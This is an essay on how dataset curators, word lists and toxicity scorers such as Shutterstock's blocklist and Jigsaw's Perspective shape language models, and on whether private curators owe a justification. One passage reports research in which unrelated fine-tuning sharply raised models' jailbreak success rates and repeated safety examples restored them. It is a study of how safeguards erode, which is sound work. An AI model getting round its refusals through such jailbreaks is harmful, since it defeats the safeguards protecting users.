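Post-training is the last stage, and its data is meant to shape behaviour, so it could override much of what pretraining taught. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models of three to eight billion parameters throughout this stage by repeatedly asking them 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate sample answers, the choice of dataset largely determined the views the model expressed. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, one model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, that probability rose by only one point, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15. Later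 training on pairs of better and worse answers rarely changed these views.

A developer can also reverse a model's political lean. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eleven copies of an eight-billion-parameter model on survey questions that divide American Democrats and Republicans. The resulting copies ranged from siding entirely with Republicans to siding almost entirely with Democrats. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on a roughly even mixture of answers, brought every copy back to the middle.

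Such an effect may not require much data. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes fine-tuning ten models on replies that expressed a reaction but almost never stated the belief behind it. The models' choices still shifted towards that belief, by 18 to 23 points in the four models the researchers trained several times. Post-training itself also seems to affect how models behave. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that it made models across families and sizes slightly worse at matching human behaviour.

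Developers can also overrule upstream curators before pretraining, by filtering the data again. For *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, developers took Hugging Face's FineWeb and FineWeb-2 and removed more material, from sites that block well-known AI crawlers. The Wikipedia results show that removing a famous source can have little effect on a model's average scores.

### What later training leaves in place

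This case is strongest for attitudes, but part of it only moves the influence to other curators, the people who compiled WildChat and Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat makes models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model known for cautious replies. If so, whoever picks WildChat passes on OpenAI's caution, perhaps without meaning to.

A developer who starts from someone else's filtered corpus can filter it further, but can recover pages already removed only by going back to the raw crawl or finding another source.

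The fine-tuning experiments also do not show that post-training erases what a model learned in pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues left pretraining for future work. Liu and colleagues removed leanings that they had themselves added by fine-tuning, and even this did not always work. When the last stage used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, an even mixture left the models close to where they had started.

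A proper test of whether pretraining's influence survives post-training gives identical post-training to models with different pretraining. Tice and colleagues did this, using 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text made the bad choice 34 percent of the time, and the one with added good portrayals did so 9 percent of the time. But the model with added bad portrayals also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The influence of pretraining survived, but not always in the direction the data would suggest. The post-training examples were mostly about misuse by users rather than the dangers in the scenarios, and a commercial developer could choose examples that address those dangers more directly.

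Adding the good portrayals only at the very end of pretraining, with about a tenth as many invented documents, worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the model made bad choices 15 percent of the time with the late addition and 13 percent with the documents included throughout. A developer who takes over a nearly finished model can therefore do much of what an earlier curator could.

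Some effects of curation fade faster than others under further training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on material about desirable values from the start of pretraining with models given it later. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened those values in all the models, but those given the material from the start stayed ahead. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, fell sharply in all of them. The success rate of one set of jailbreaks rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and repeating some of the old safety examples brought it back down. In a single run reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), unrelated training also weakened a behaviour instilled by fine-tuning, but more slowly in a model that had an extra training stage on the subject beforehand.

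Habits of thought can persist as well. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped fine-tuning datasets between models to test whether cognitive biases, the irrational choices psychologists study in people, followed the data or stayed with the pretrained model. It traces the biases to pretraining and finds that fine-tuning modifies them. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found a more mixed pattern in how well small models' confidence matched their accuracy. Differences between nine pretraining mixtures largely carried over for common-sense questions but tended to reverse for questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

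Traces of individual documents survive post-training surprisingly well. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 trained with and without particular documents. After both versions went through the same post-training, about nine tenths of the measured difference between them remained. This shows that the model still carries evidence of the text, but not that one page changes its answers.

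### Signs of influence in commercial models

Outsiders cannot retrain the commercial models that most people use, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. Waight and colleagues gave several commercial models the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly, which suggests that they had seen such text in training. The team also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. For questions on other subjects, the figure was about 50 percent.

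The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that each contain most of the world's speakers of their language, commercial models tended to describe a government more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, so it is not limited to older models.

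These correlations have other possible explanations. People who write in a language may think better of their government for reasons unrelated to state media. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's home region affects its training data, languages and moderation rules all at once, and that outsiders cannot easily separate their effects. The Llama 2 experiment makes it plausible that training data has an effect, but it doesn't show how much of the pattern in commercial products comes from data.

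If the data is responsible, curators have let state-coordinated media through rather than choosing it. Waight and colleagues found long passages from such media in 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus that draws on Common Crawl. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of official outlets would have missed most of them. The share can be much higher in languages with less text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media at up to 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur.

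### How much influence each curator has

Common Crawl has considerable influence over what models can learn, especially about subjects and in languages that few other sources cover. Developers with their own crawlers can fill some of the gaps. Because the experiments remove the entire archive, they are weak evidence about the effects of Common Crawl's actual choices, such as how many pages to take from each site.

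Dataset maintainers probably have more influence over a model's knowledge and language than anyone except its developers, at least where others build directly on their corpora. Their deletions affect every model trained on the resulting data. On the evidence, they have much less influence over a model's attitudes, unless they deliberately add material as Tice and colleagues did.

How much word lists and scoring tools affect a model depends heavily on the settings that other curators choose. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, a lenient Perspective threshold barely changed question answering, while the strictest one clearly damaged it. *Deep Ignorance* shows that a blocklist aimed at one subject can remove most of a model's knowledge of it.

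The people who write and rate post-training examples have the most direct influence on a model's attitudes, and training can magnify that influence. Liu and colleagues found that a model's direct answers to questions covered in the data favored the majority view by a larger margin than the data did. Smaller models trained on the first model's output picked up the same leaning, even when that output contained no opinion questions. The more discretion developers' guidelines leave to annotators and their firms, the more of this influence belongs to them rather than to the developers.

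Developers make the final decisions about a model's attitudes, because they choose the final data and the training method. They have less control over knowledge that an upstream curator has removed, because they have to notice it is missing before they can restore it.

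## Word lists and scoring tools that became shared defaults

Developers have the final say over what goes into a model, but some of the filters they apply come from people who never set out to influence AI. Usually, somebody writes a tool for their own work and gives it away. A prominent project with a similar need adopts it because it is free and easy to install. Later projects copy the prominent one, partly to save work and partly to keep their results comparable, since a team that tries a new method and also changes the filter can't easily tell whether the method or the data explains a better score. After a few years the tool is the default, and its author has some power over models they may never have heard of. A list of rude words and a tool that scores comments for rudeness both spread this way.

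### A list for search suggestions

Shutterstock, an American stock photo company, wanted to keep obscene words out of its autocomplete and automatic recommendations. According to its *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), the company chose each entry by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It admitted that the answer was subjective, varied between cultures and was only a best guess. A bad guess would do little harm, because the filter only withheld a suggestion.

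The company put the list on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it if they give credit. It invited the public to add words, especially in other languages, and the list now includes words in Kabyle, Esperanto and Klingon. Programmers outside the company have used it to keep obscenities out of online polls and to spot vandalised place names on a public map.

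In 2019 researchers at Google used the list much more harshly when they built C4, a dataset for training a language model called T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) states in a single sentence that they removed any page containing any word on the list. "Sex" is on the list, so the rule would have removed a beekeeping club's page explaining how a queen controls the sex of her eggs. The only reason given, which also covers several other rules, is that much of the crawl, including offensive language, dummy text and computer code, seemed unlikely to help with the tasks the researchers wanted to test, such as summarising news, answering questions and translating. That may have been good enough for their own experiments, but they also released C4 for other people to train on.

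### What the list removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues recovered the deleted pages by building C4 twice from the same crawl, with and without the blocklist. Without the blocklist, C4 had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens; with it, C4 had 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The list removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens, because deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as surviving ones. A single match removed a page, so long pages were more likely to be deleted whatever their subject.

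Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages and used a program to sort them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 of the groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics.

They then looked for 22 kinds of reference to gender identity, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each one they calculated its association with removal, which amounts to:

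association = log (removal rate for pages with the term / removal rate for all pages)

A value of zero means that the filter removes pages with the term as often as any others. The association was strongest for words about sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual"). The researchers also read a small sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Most were the kind of page the filter was meant to catch, but the researchers judged 22 percent of those with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

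They identified each document's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, matched by location to American census data on race and ethnicity. The model assigned each document to the most likely of four varieties of English.

| Most likely variety | Removed by the blocklist | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
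| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These rates may be unreliable, since a model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages, and the dialect classifier that Deas and colleagues checked was often wrong about C4. The dialect model and the blocklist may also respond to the same words. The blocklist includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and that slur could lead the model to label a page African American. The blocklist also can't explain most of the scarcity of African American English. Judging by the removal rate, African American English made up only about 0.1 percent of the documents before the blocklist was applied, so most of the shortfall came from the crawl, the other filters or the dialect model itself.

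Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web text at all. Hateful writing may contain no listed word, and a word can be insulting or friendly depending on who uses it. They also expect models trained on C4 to handle text by and about minorities poorly, though they trained no models to test this. Their figures make a strong case against deleting a page for one match with this list, but are less informative about a list made for filtering web text or a rule that allows a few matches.

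*What Are They Filtering Out?* reports a later test on a 2024 crawl, which points to another imbalance. In sentences about people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, the list would have removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of the mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it would have removed 3 percent of the mentions of women and 1.6 percent of the mentions of men. Some of the gap comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions would have been removed. The most frequent match was "dick", which is also a short form of the name Richard.

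### Who still uses the list

The list was still in use in 2026, though applied less strictly. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) describe a small German and English model from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They cite C4 as a precedent and use the list's German and English versions, but they delete a document only if more than one word in 200 is on the list, to avoid losing pages with an isolated swear word. A 600-word page on bees could mention sex twice and be kept. Other recent projects mark or search for the words instead of deleting pages. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) notes that FineWeb2, Hugging Face's multilingual corpus, flags matches with a profanity list, and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes using the Shutterstock list to search for harmful material in the training data of Apertus, the open multilingual model.

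The makers of many popular models don't disclose in their technical reports whether they use the list. *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a survey of 55 technical reports, found no mention of filters against harmful text in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and several other models. In its report on Gemma, Google says only that it used "heuristics and model-based classifiers".

### One company's idea of toxicity

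Google's Jigsaw unit launched Perspective in 2017, when publishers and platforms were struggling with abuse in online discussions. The tool gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. By February 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021).

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) traces in detail why researchers also adopted Perspective. The tool was free, fast and simple, and it carried Google's name. It was better than academic tools at detecting hate speech in real online discussions, though all of them did badly. Two influential tests of language models then used it: RealToxicityPrompts, which checks whether a model continues a sentence abusively, and HELM, which compares dozens of models on many tasks. Anyone who wanted to compare a new model with published results now needed Perspective scores.

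Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues object that abuse doesn't reliably drive people away. In one experiment they cite, removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there. They also found that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions allowed annotators to label it toxic for either reason. Because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, outsiders can measure the tool's biases but can't trace their causes. In one test, the tool gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

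The tool also has limits that matter more for web pages than for comments. It scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so a curator who submits a whole page gets a score for only its opening lines. Jigsaw also adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than on the web. Suppose 80 percent of the comments that score 0.8 in that collection are toxic, and 2 percent of all pages in a crawl are toxic. If the tool separates toxic pages from harmless ones as well as it separates comments, only about 7.5 percent of the pages that score 0.8 will be toxic. Filtering at a threshold that looks cautious could therefore remove mostly harmless pages.

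### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded insults change. But users could not stay with an old version, and Jigsaw told them that it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text. The RealToxicityPrompts dataset, built in 2020, contained about 100,000 passages, selected so that 25,000 fell in each quarter of the scoring range. By February 2023, only 5,228 scored in the top quarter. A curator who deleted everything above 0.75 would therefore have removed about a fifth as many of these passages in 2023 as in 2020.

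Model rankings also changed. HELM had been running for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text its 37 models had already generated. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

### The same scores as target and test

Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues found, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Most of the others tested Perspective itself or used it to study online discussion. Filtering determines what a model can learn. Evaluation can also influence models, without changing the existing data, because developers use the scores to decide which model counts as safe and may then train the next one to score better.

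Perspective sometimes removes little when curators use it as a filter. In the test on mentions of named people, deleting sentences that scored 0.8 or more removed just over 0.1 percent of the mentions in every group, far less than Shutterstock's list did. The word list is less selective than Perspective at that setting, although Perspective has had more influence on research.

The more serious worry is using the same tool to filter training data and to test the resulting model. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. If a curator filters with such a scorer, the model is trained on fewer sentences of this kind and may write fewer of them. If the developer then tests the model with the same scorer, the model scores better for avoiding the subject, so the effect of the original error looks like an improvement. Hartmann and colleagues describe the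 same circularity in methods for making models less abusive, where researchers used Perspective scores both as training labels and as the measure of success. They argue from published cases and have not measured how much the errors grow. A different kind of test can expose the damage, as Longpre and colleagues showed by separately testing how well models recognised toxicity.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that there is less demand for a separate tool now that AI has advanced, and that Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another one. After that date, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to repeat a Perspective filter or check an old score. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but these can't be used to score new text.

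Jigsaw's judgements will outlast the service. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, as was a classifier that the Allen Institute used to clean its Dolma corpus. Other replacements have versions of the old problem. OpenAI's free moderation service can change while keeping the same name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, models that anyone can download, let users write their own definition of harm, so whoever writes the definition decides what counts as harmful.

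### Who is responsible

Shutterstock deserves little blame. It said what the list was for, warned that the choices were subjective, and had no control over what Google did with it. Holding people responsible for every later use of something they give away would mostly discourage them from sharing. But once an author learns that a tool has spread far beyond its purpose, adding a warning at the top of the page takes almost no effort.

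Jigsaw's position is different because it ran a service instead of publishing a file. It produced every score itself, could change the scores overnight, and encouraged researchers to rely on them. It may not have sought power over training data, but it knew researchers were using the tool and kept sole control of it, which is a good reason to expect numbered versions and an orderly handover. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines. They point out that in 2022 Meta handed Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons instead of closing it. They add that Jigsaw published far more about its tool's failings than its commercial competitors did, which partly explains why critics have so much to discuss.

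C4's makers, as the first to adopt the word list, bear more of the responsibility for it. They took a filter meant to withhold suggestions and used it to delete whole pages. Checking a small sample of those pages would have shown them that the filter was removing medical and legal texts. They could reply that they were preparing data for one set of experiments and could not have known how many others would use it, but their decision to release the corpus weakens that defence.

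Those who copied the rule before 2021 could plausibly assume that Google had checked it. They could no longer assume this after Dodge and colleagues published their findings, along with a publicly downloadable version of C4 made without the blocklist. Comparability is a good reason to keep a known flaw in an experiment that compares two training methods, since the flaw affects both models equally, but a poor reason to keep it in a product. Each copier may well be right that its own choice made little difference, but a default consists entirely of such choices. Hartmann and colleagues make a similar argument about their own profession, which kept using Perspective after its problems were known and gave little credit to anyone who might have built a replacement.

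The best defence of the list is that anybody can read it. Because the rule and code are also public, researchers could rebuild the deleted pages and count them. Fraunhofer's team could keep the words and drop the one-match rule. Someone has published a successor, *LDNOOBW V2*, because Shutterstock's list is no longer maintained. A curator who replaced the list with a secret classifier might make fewer mistakes, but outsiders couldn't check.

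Still, publishing a list only helps if someone examines it. The first thorough count of what the list had removed from C4 came two years after the description of the corpus, and developers were training models on C4 in the meantime. Replacing the list doesn't guarantee better judgement either. Its successor has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, merged from other lists found around the web, many of them also unmaintained. Its compiler is still asking native speakers to check the words.

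## What legitimacy means for a private curator

Shutterstock influences what language models learn, although it never asked for that influence and nobody granted it. A critic might call this influence illegitimate, a word with two meanings that people easily confuse. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) separates them when discussing bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for countries without being governments. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the descriptive sense if people widely believe that it has this right. An opinion poll can measure the belief but can't show whether it is correct.

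### Acceptance and the right to decide

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), a review of research on organisations, sorts descriptive legitimacy by its source. It is pragmatic when people accept an organisation because it serves their interests, moral when they approve of it, and cognitive when they find it easy to understand or take it for granted. Common Crawl probably has all three among developers. Its archive is free, many researchers approve of open data, and some teams may never have considered starting anywhere else. Most people whose pages are in the archive have no opinion of it, so nobody can claim that they accept it.

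In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that law should aim for public acceptance of AI as well as for safe and useful systems. Social media companies gave far more people an audience, but the public still came to ask why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Curators also have a practical reason to seek acceptance, since site owners who reject a crawler can block it. But acceptance may be undeserved, because a curator could be popular only because nobody knows what it deletes.

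Normative legitimacy is harder to apply to curators. For Buchanan and Keohane, the right to rule gives people a reason to follow a rule, or at least not to obstruct it, whatever they think of its content. Someone who has agreed to a club's rules has such a reason even when a rule is silly. A curator gives no orders to the beekeepers whose page it deletes, so they have nothing to obey. But it can still be legitimate in the sense of having standing, which means being entitled to make decisions that affect others. People who dislike its decisions then have reason to press for better ones instead of trying to defeat them. If Common Crawl is legitimate but flawed, the beekeepers should ask it to improve, whereas if it is illegitimate, they have much less reason to refrain from filling their pages with text meant to spoil the archive.

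Legality does not give a curator this standing. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an institution is legitimate simply because states set it up lawfully, partly because many states are tyrannies with no legitimacy to pass on. Similarly, a court ruling that a curator may copy web pages shows only that the pages' owners can't use the courts to stop it. Law can still lend a curator some legitimacy. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that democratic publics use law to settle conflicts between values. A curator can therefore cite a parliament's decision to permit a practice after debating it, but has no such decision to cite when the law doesn't address a practice because nobody foresaw it.

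*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) argues that good results are not enough to make a private company's power legitimate. During the Covid pandemic, Google and Apple decided how contact-tracing apps could work on their phones, and chose a design that put privacy first but could not support tracing by health workers. Lazar objects that this decision belonged to the health authorities of democracies, whether or not the companies struck the right balance.

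Buchanan and Keohane warn against requiring legitimate institutions to be fully just. People disagree about what justice requires, and if they supported only institutions they considered fully just, they could rarely agree to support any. A curator can therefore make bad decisions and still be legitimate. Popularity is not enough to make a curator legitimate, since most users might be happy with a filter that removes text in a minority's dialect.

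Philosophers developed many of these ideas for states, but scholars of international relations also apply them to private bodies. *Private Authority and International Affairs* (Haufler, Porter and Cutler, 1999) describes firms that cooperate across borders to set rules for themselves and others. *Matter of Perspective* (Goldmann, 2016) argues that a body exercises public authority when it acts on behalf of a community towards that community's own members, but that the same act may be private authority towards outsiders. This distinction fits curators well. Researchers who agree on a standard filter for their experiments are governing themselves, but for the beekeepers, who had no part in the agreement, the filter is someone else's decision.

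### The argument for a duty to justify

The case that curators owe the public a justification has five steps:

1. Curation shapes AI systems that many people rely on.
2. It settles questions of value on which people reasonably disagree.
3. The people affected cannot easily avoid the results.
4. Anyone with power of that kind must be able to justify it to the people affected.
5. Curators therefore owe those people a justification.

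Much of the reasoning comes from philosophers who write about AI systems rather than datasets, and every step is open to challenge.

Most curators have only a small influence on any one model, and they affect its attitudes less than its knowledge. But small effects can add up. Lazar gives the example of someone who can shift each voter in an evenly divided country by a fraction of a percent, which is very little power over any one voter but a lot over the election. Effects add up like this only when they go in the same direction, as when a filter consistently disfavours one dialect rather than making random mistakes.

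It may also be unclear who holds this influence. In Lazar's account, only agents exercise power, though social structures such as norms can give them that power. A default word list works somewhat like a norm, because no single developer controls it. This doesn't defeat the argument, but it raises the question of who could change the outcome, and that may not be the person who wrote the list.

The evidence on quality filters supports the claim about values. But that doesn't mean the public must settle the disagreements, because experts might do it instead. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses a rule for people who are unsure which moral view is right. The rule is to score each option under every view, weight the scores by how likely each view is to be correct, and choose the option with the highest total.

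Suppose a curator is deciding whether to keep frank pages about sex. On one view, keeping them is worth 10 points because they inform people. On another, it is worth −20 because they are indecent. Deleting them is worth 0 on either view. If the curator gives the first view a weight of 70 percent and the second 30 percent, keeping the pages scores 7 − 6 = 1, so the curator keeps them. If the weights are 60 and 40 percent, keeping them scores 6 − 8 = −2, so the curator deletes them.

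The rule makes the curator's reasoning visible, but people will disagree about the weights and points as much as they did about the pages. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) therefore sets the goal of finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than finding the true moral principles.

The claim that people cannot avoid the results is the easiest to challenge. Steingrüber and Baum compare AI to a supermarket that sells only vegan food. The shop doesn't coerce anyone as long as customers can go elsewhere. Likewise, an assistant that refuses to order meat doesn't coerce its users as long as they can switch to another assistant or buy the meat themselves. By the same reasoning, anyone who dislikes one model's answers can try another.

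But switching helps only if the other model is different, and two rival products may have learned from the same filtered pages. Steingrüber and Baum accept that people may face coercion once a system becomes the standard for some purpose. Staying may also not be a free choice if leaving would do serious harm, as Buchanan and Keohane say of weak countries that could in theory stay out of the World Trade Organization. Some of the people affected are not customers. The beekeepers lose their small influence on a model's answers about mites whether or not they use it, and someone claiming benefits can't choose which model the benefits office uses. This claim is therefore strong for a curator of the only large corpus in a language and weak for a curator of one of a dozen English corpora, provided that developers use different ones.

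People also exercise plenty of power without owing anyone a justification. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, tests any power by asking what it is for, how its holder uses it and who gave them the right to it. Lazar concedes in a footnote that someone acting within their own proper domain passes the last two tests trivially. The editor of a small magazine, for instance, can choose its poems however she likes.

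*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) also limits the demand, applying it only to practices that maintain fair conditions in society over time or have a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's life chances. Its examples are AI systems in courts, welfare offices and banks. A private goal is not enough to justify a system in such places, and people are entitled to reasons they could accept despite their different beliefs. Most corpora are several steps away from these uses, but a general-purpose model can end up in a welfare office, and the curators of its data may have no way of knowing.

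No justification will satisfy everyone, and Steingrüber and Baum worry that principles acceptable to all may have too little content to decide much. But a curator does not need unanimous agreement to justify itself. It can offer reasons to the people affected, who can then contest them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between doing this and reasoning alone.

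Even if somebody must justify what a model has learned, that may be the developer's job. Buchanan and Keohane use "duty dumping" for the mistake of giving an institution a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Anyone who claims that curators owe a justification must also show that curators are the right people to give it.

### The case that publishing a dataset rules nobody

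The strongest opposing view is that private curators need no mandate. On this view, compiling a dataset is a form of expression or research, much like editing an anthology. Curators give no orders, and nobody is penalized for ignoring their datasets. Developers freely decide whether to use a dataset, earn the money and deal with the users, so only those who build and deploy models need a mandate. Requiring one from curators would be like licensing editors. It would fall hardest on those who publish their work, while companies that curate in secret would carry on as before.

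Much of this is right. Steingrüber and Baum similarly say that if an AI system coerces its users, the main coercer is whoever set its constraints. Freedom of expression also protects bad taste, so nobody needs permission to publish a one-sided word list. But a right to publish does not remove every duty to explain. Newspapers, for example, can print without a licence, but readers still expect them to correct their mistakes.

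The opposing view also depends on developers being able to see what a curator did and undo it. When they can't recover deleted pages, or don't know that any are missing, the curator has in effect made the final decision. Jigsaw and the annotation firms also go beyond publishing, because they supply judgements as a service.

### From an unused list to a sole supplier

If a retired teacher posts a list of words she finds crude on her website and nobody uses it, she has nothing to justify under either view. The list may be prudish or even bigoted, but it gives her no power over anyone.

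Ten developers then adopt the list without telling her, and a hundred million people use their models. On the opposing view, the developers owe these people a justification because they chose to use the list for this purpose. That is a better answer than the five-step argument gives. Read strictly, that argument implies that she owes all of them a justification for something she did years ago and doesn't know became important, which can't be right.

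Next, a cancer charity writes to tell her that pages about breast examinations are being deleted because of the list. She now knows about a harm that a few words from her might reduce, so she should at least put a warning on the page. On the opposing view, her responsibilities haven't changed, since she is still only publishing a list. She can't recall the copies, and expecting her to maintain the list for the rest of her life would be duty dumping. She may also keep the words on it if she still thinks they are crude. But if she starts recommending the list for training AI, she takes on much more responsibility, because she is inviting others to rely on her judgement.

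Few people think libraries are illegitimate, although librarians choose books by contested standards for readers who never voted for them. This is consistent with the argument, because a public library already has an answer to the demand for justification. A council funds it and can replace its managers, readers can request books or complain, and the catalogue shows what it holds. A book it turns down is usually available elsewhere. A private library is more like the editor's magazine. Corpus curators have a librarian's discretion, but usually no council oversees them, and a model's users have no catalogue to show them what is missing.

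Finally, suppose one foundation has the only large corpus in a small language, and every model learns the language from it. If the foundation drops a regional dialect, no model handles that dialect well, and users gain nothing by switching models. Developers don't deserve all the blame, because they had no other corpus to choose. The opposing view fails here, even though the foundation only publishes data and never sought a monopoly.

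The foundation owes the language's speakers the reasons for its choices and a real chance to challenge them, though it doesn't have to collect everything that anyone wants. If the law allows, it should also release its unfiltered text so that others can make a different selection. Steingrüber and Baum similarly suggest countering coercion by AI systems by making sure that people always have several differently designed systems to choose from.

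A curator's duty therefore depends on several things as well as its influence. The duty grows as the curator's choices become harder to avoid, and as the curator learns more about their effects and has more power to change them.

### Possible grounds of legitimacy

A curator that owes a justification could base it on any of three kinds of legitimacy described in research on the European Union. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) starts from political scientist Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in making rules, and output legitimacy, which comes from how well the rules solve problems. The paper adds throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between, including its openness and efficiency. For a curator, input could mean consent or representation, output could mean competence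 or public benefit, and throughput means fair procedure.

Consent would require a curator to ask the people affected and accept a refusal. Buchanan and Keohane say that consent must also be substantially voluntary, and that it means little when a long chain of delegation separates the people who gave it from the decision. Asking only writers would not be enough, because a writer can agree to the use of a page but can't agree on readers' behalf to a filter that removes other pages.

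A curator that bases its legitimacy on competence would have to show that its filters work as it claims in every language and dialect it handles. Competence is a good basis for technical choices but a poor one for value judgements, because someone who can measure exactly what a blocklist removes has no special authority on whether that material should be removed.

Buchanan and Keohane judge an institution's public benefit against the alternatives. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if people could switch, without excessive difficulty or expense, to one that would do significantly more good. A curator would therefore have to compare its corpus with realistic alternatives, not just with having no corpus. Buchanan and Keohane also expect an institution to avoid persistent serious injustice and to live up to its own stated procedures and goals, so a curator that promised to honour removal requests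 and then ignored them would weaken its claim. They treat all these criteria as strengthening a claim to legitimacy, not as strict conditions for it.

Writers disagree about how far an institution's benefits can make it legitimate. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, holds that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the benefits they produce, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a fair agreement. Abiri argues that being useful is different from being authorised. Benefits seem enough to legitimise a curator that developers can easily replace, but not a sole supplier.

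Fair procedure would mean publishing the criteria, applying them consistently, recording changes and answering complaints. Even small curators can do most of this. Buchanan and Keohane would presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withheld the information that outsiders need to judge it.

Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, publishes reasoned opinions, but Abiri and Lazar both object that careful procedure doesn't give Meta or its board the authority to govern what people say online. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, likewise says that good process is indispensable but can't replace participation or results.

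Representation would give the people affected, or delegates they choose, a part in the decision. The better argument for it, close to Lazar's, is that people should have a say over power that governs them, even if this does not improve the decisions. Another argument is that large groups judge better than small ones. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority vote among three people is right about 65 percent of the time, and among 101 people about 98 percent. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem may apply equally well to a panel of experts, and that it assumes there is a correct answer. Voters also share sources and prejudices, so their errors are rarely independent.

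Collecting many people's judgements does not make those people representatives. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that neither crowdsourcing nor training on human ratings gives a model's answers political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are only techniques for putting values into a model, and that the public could still choose those values.

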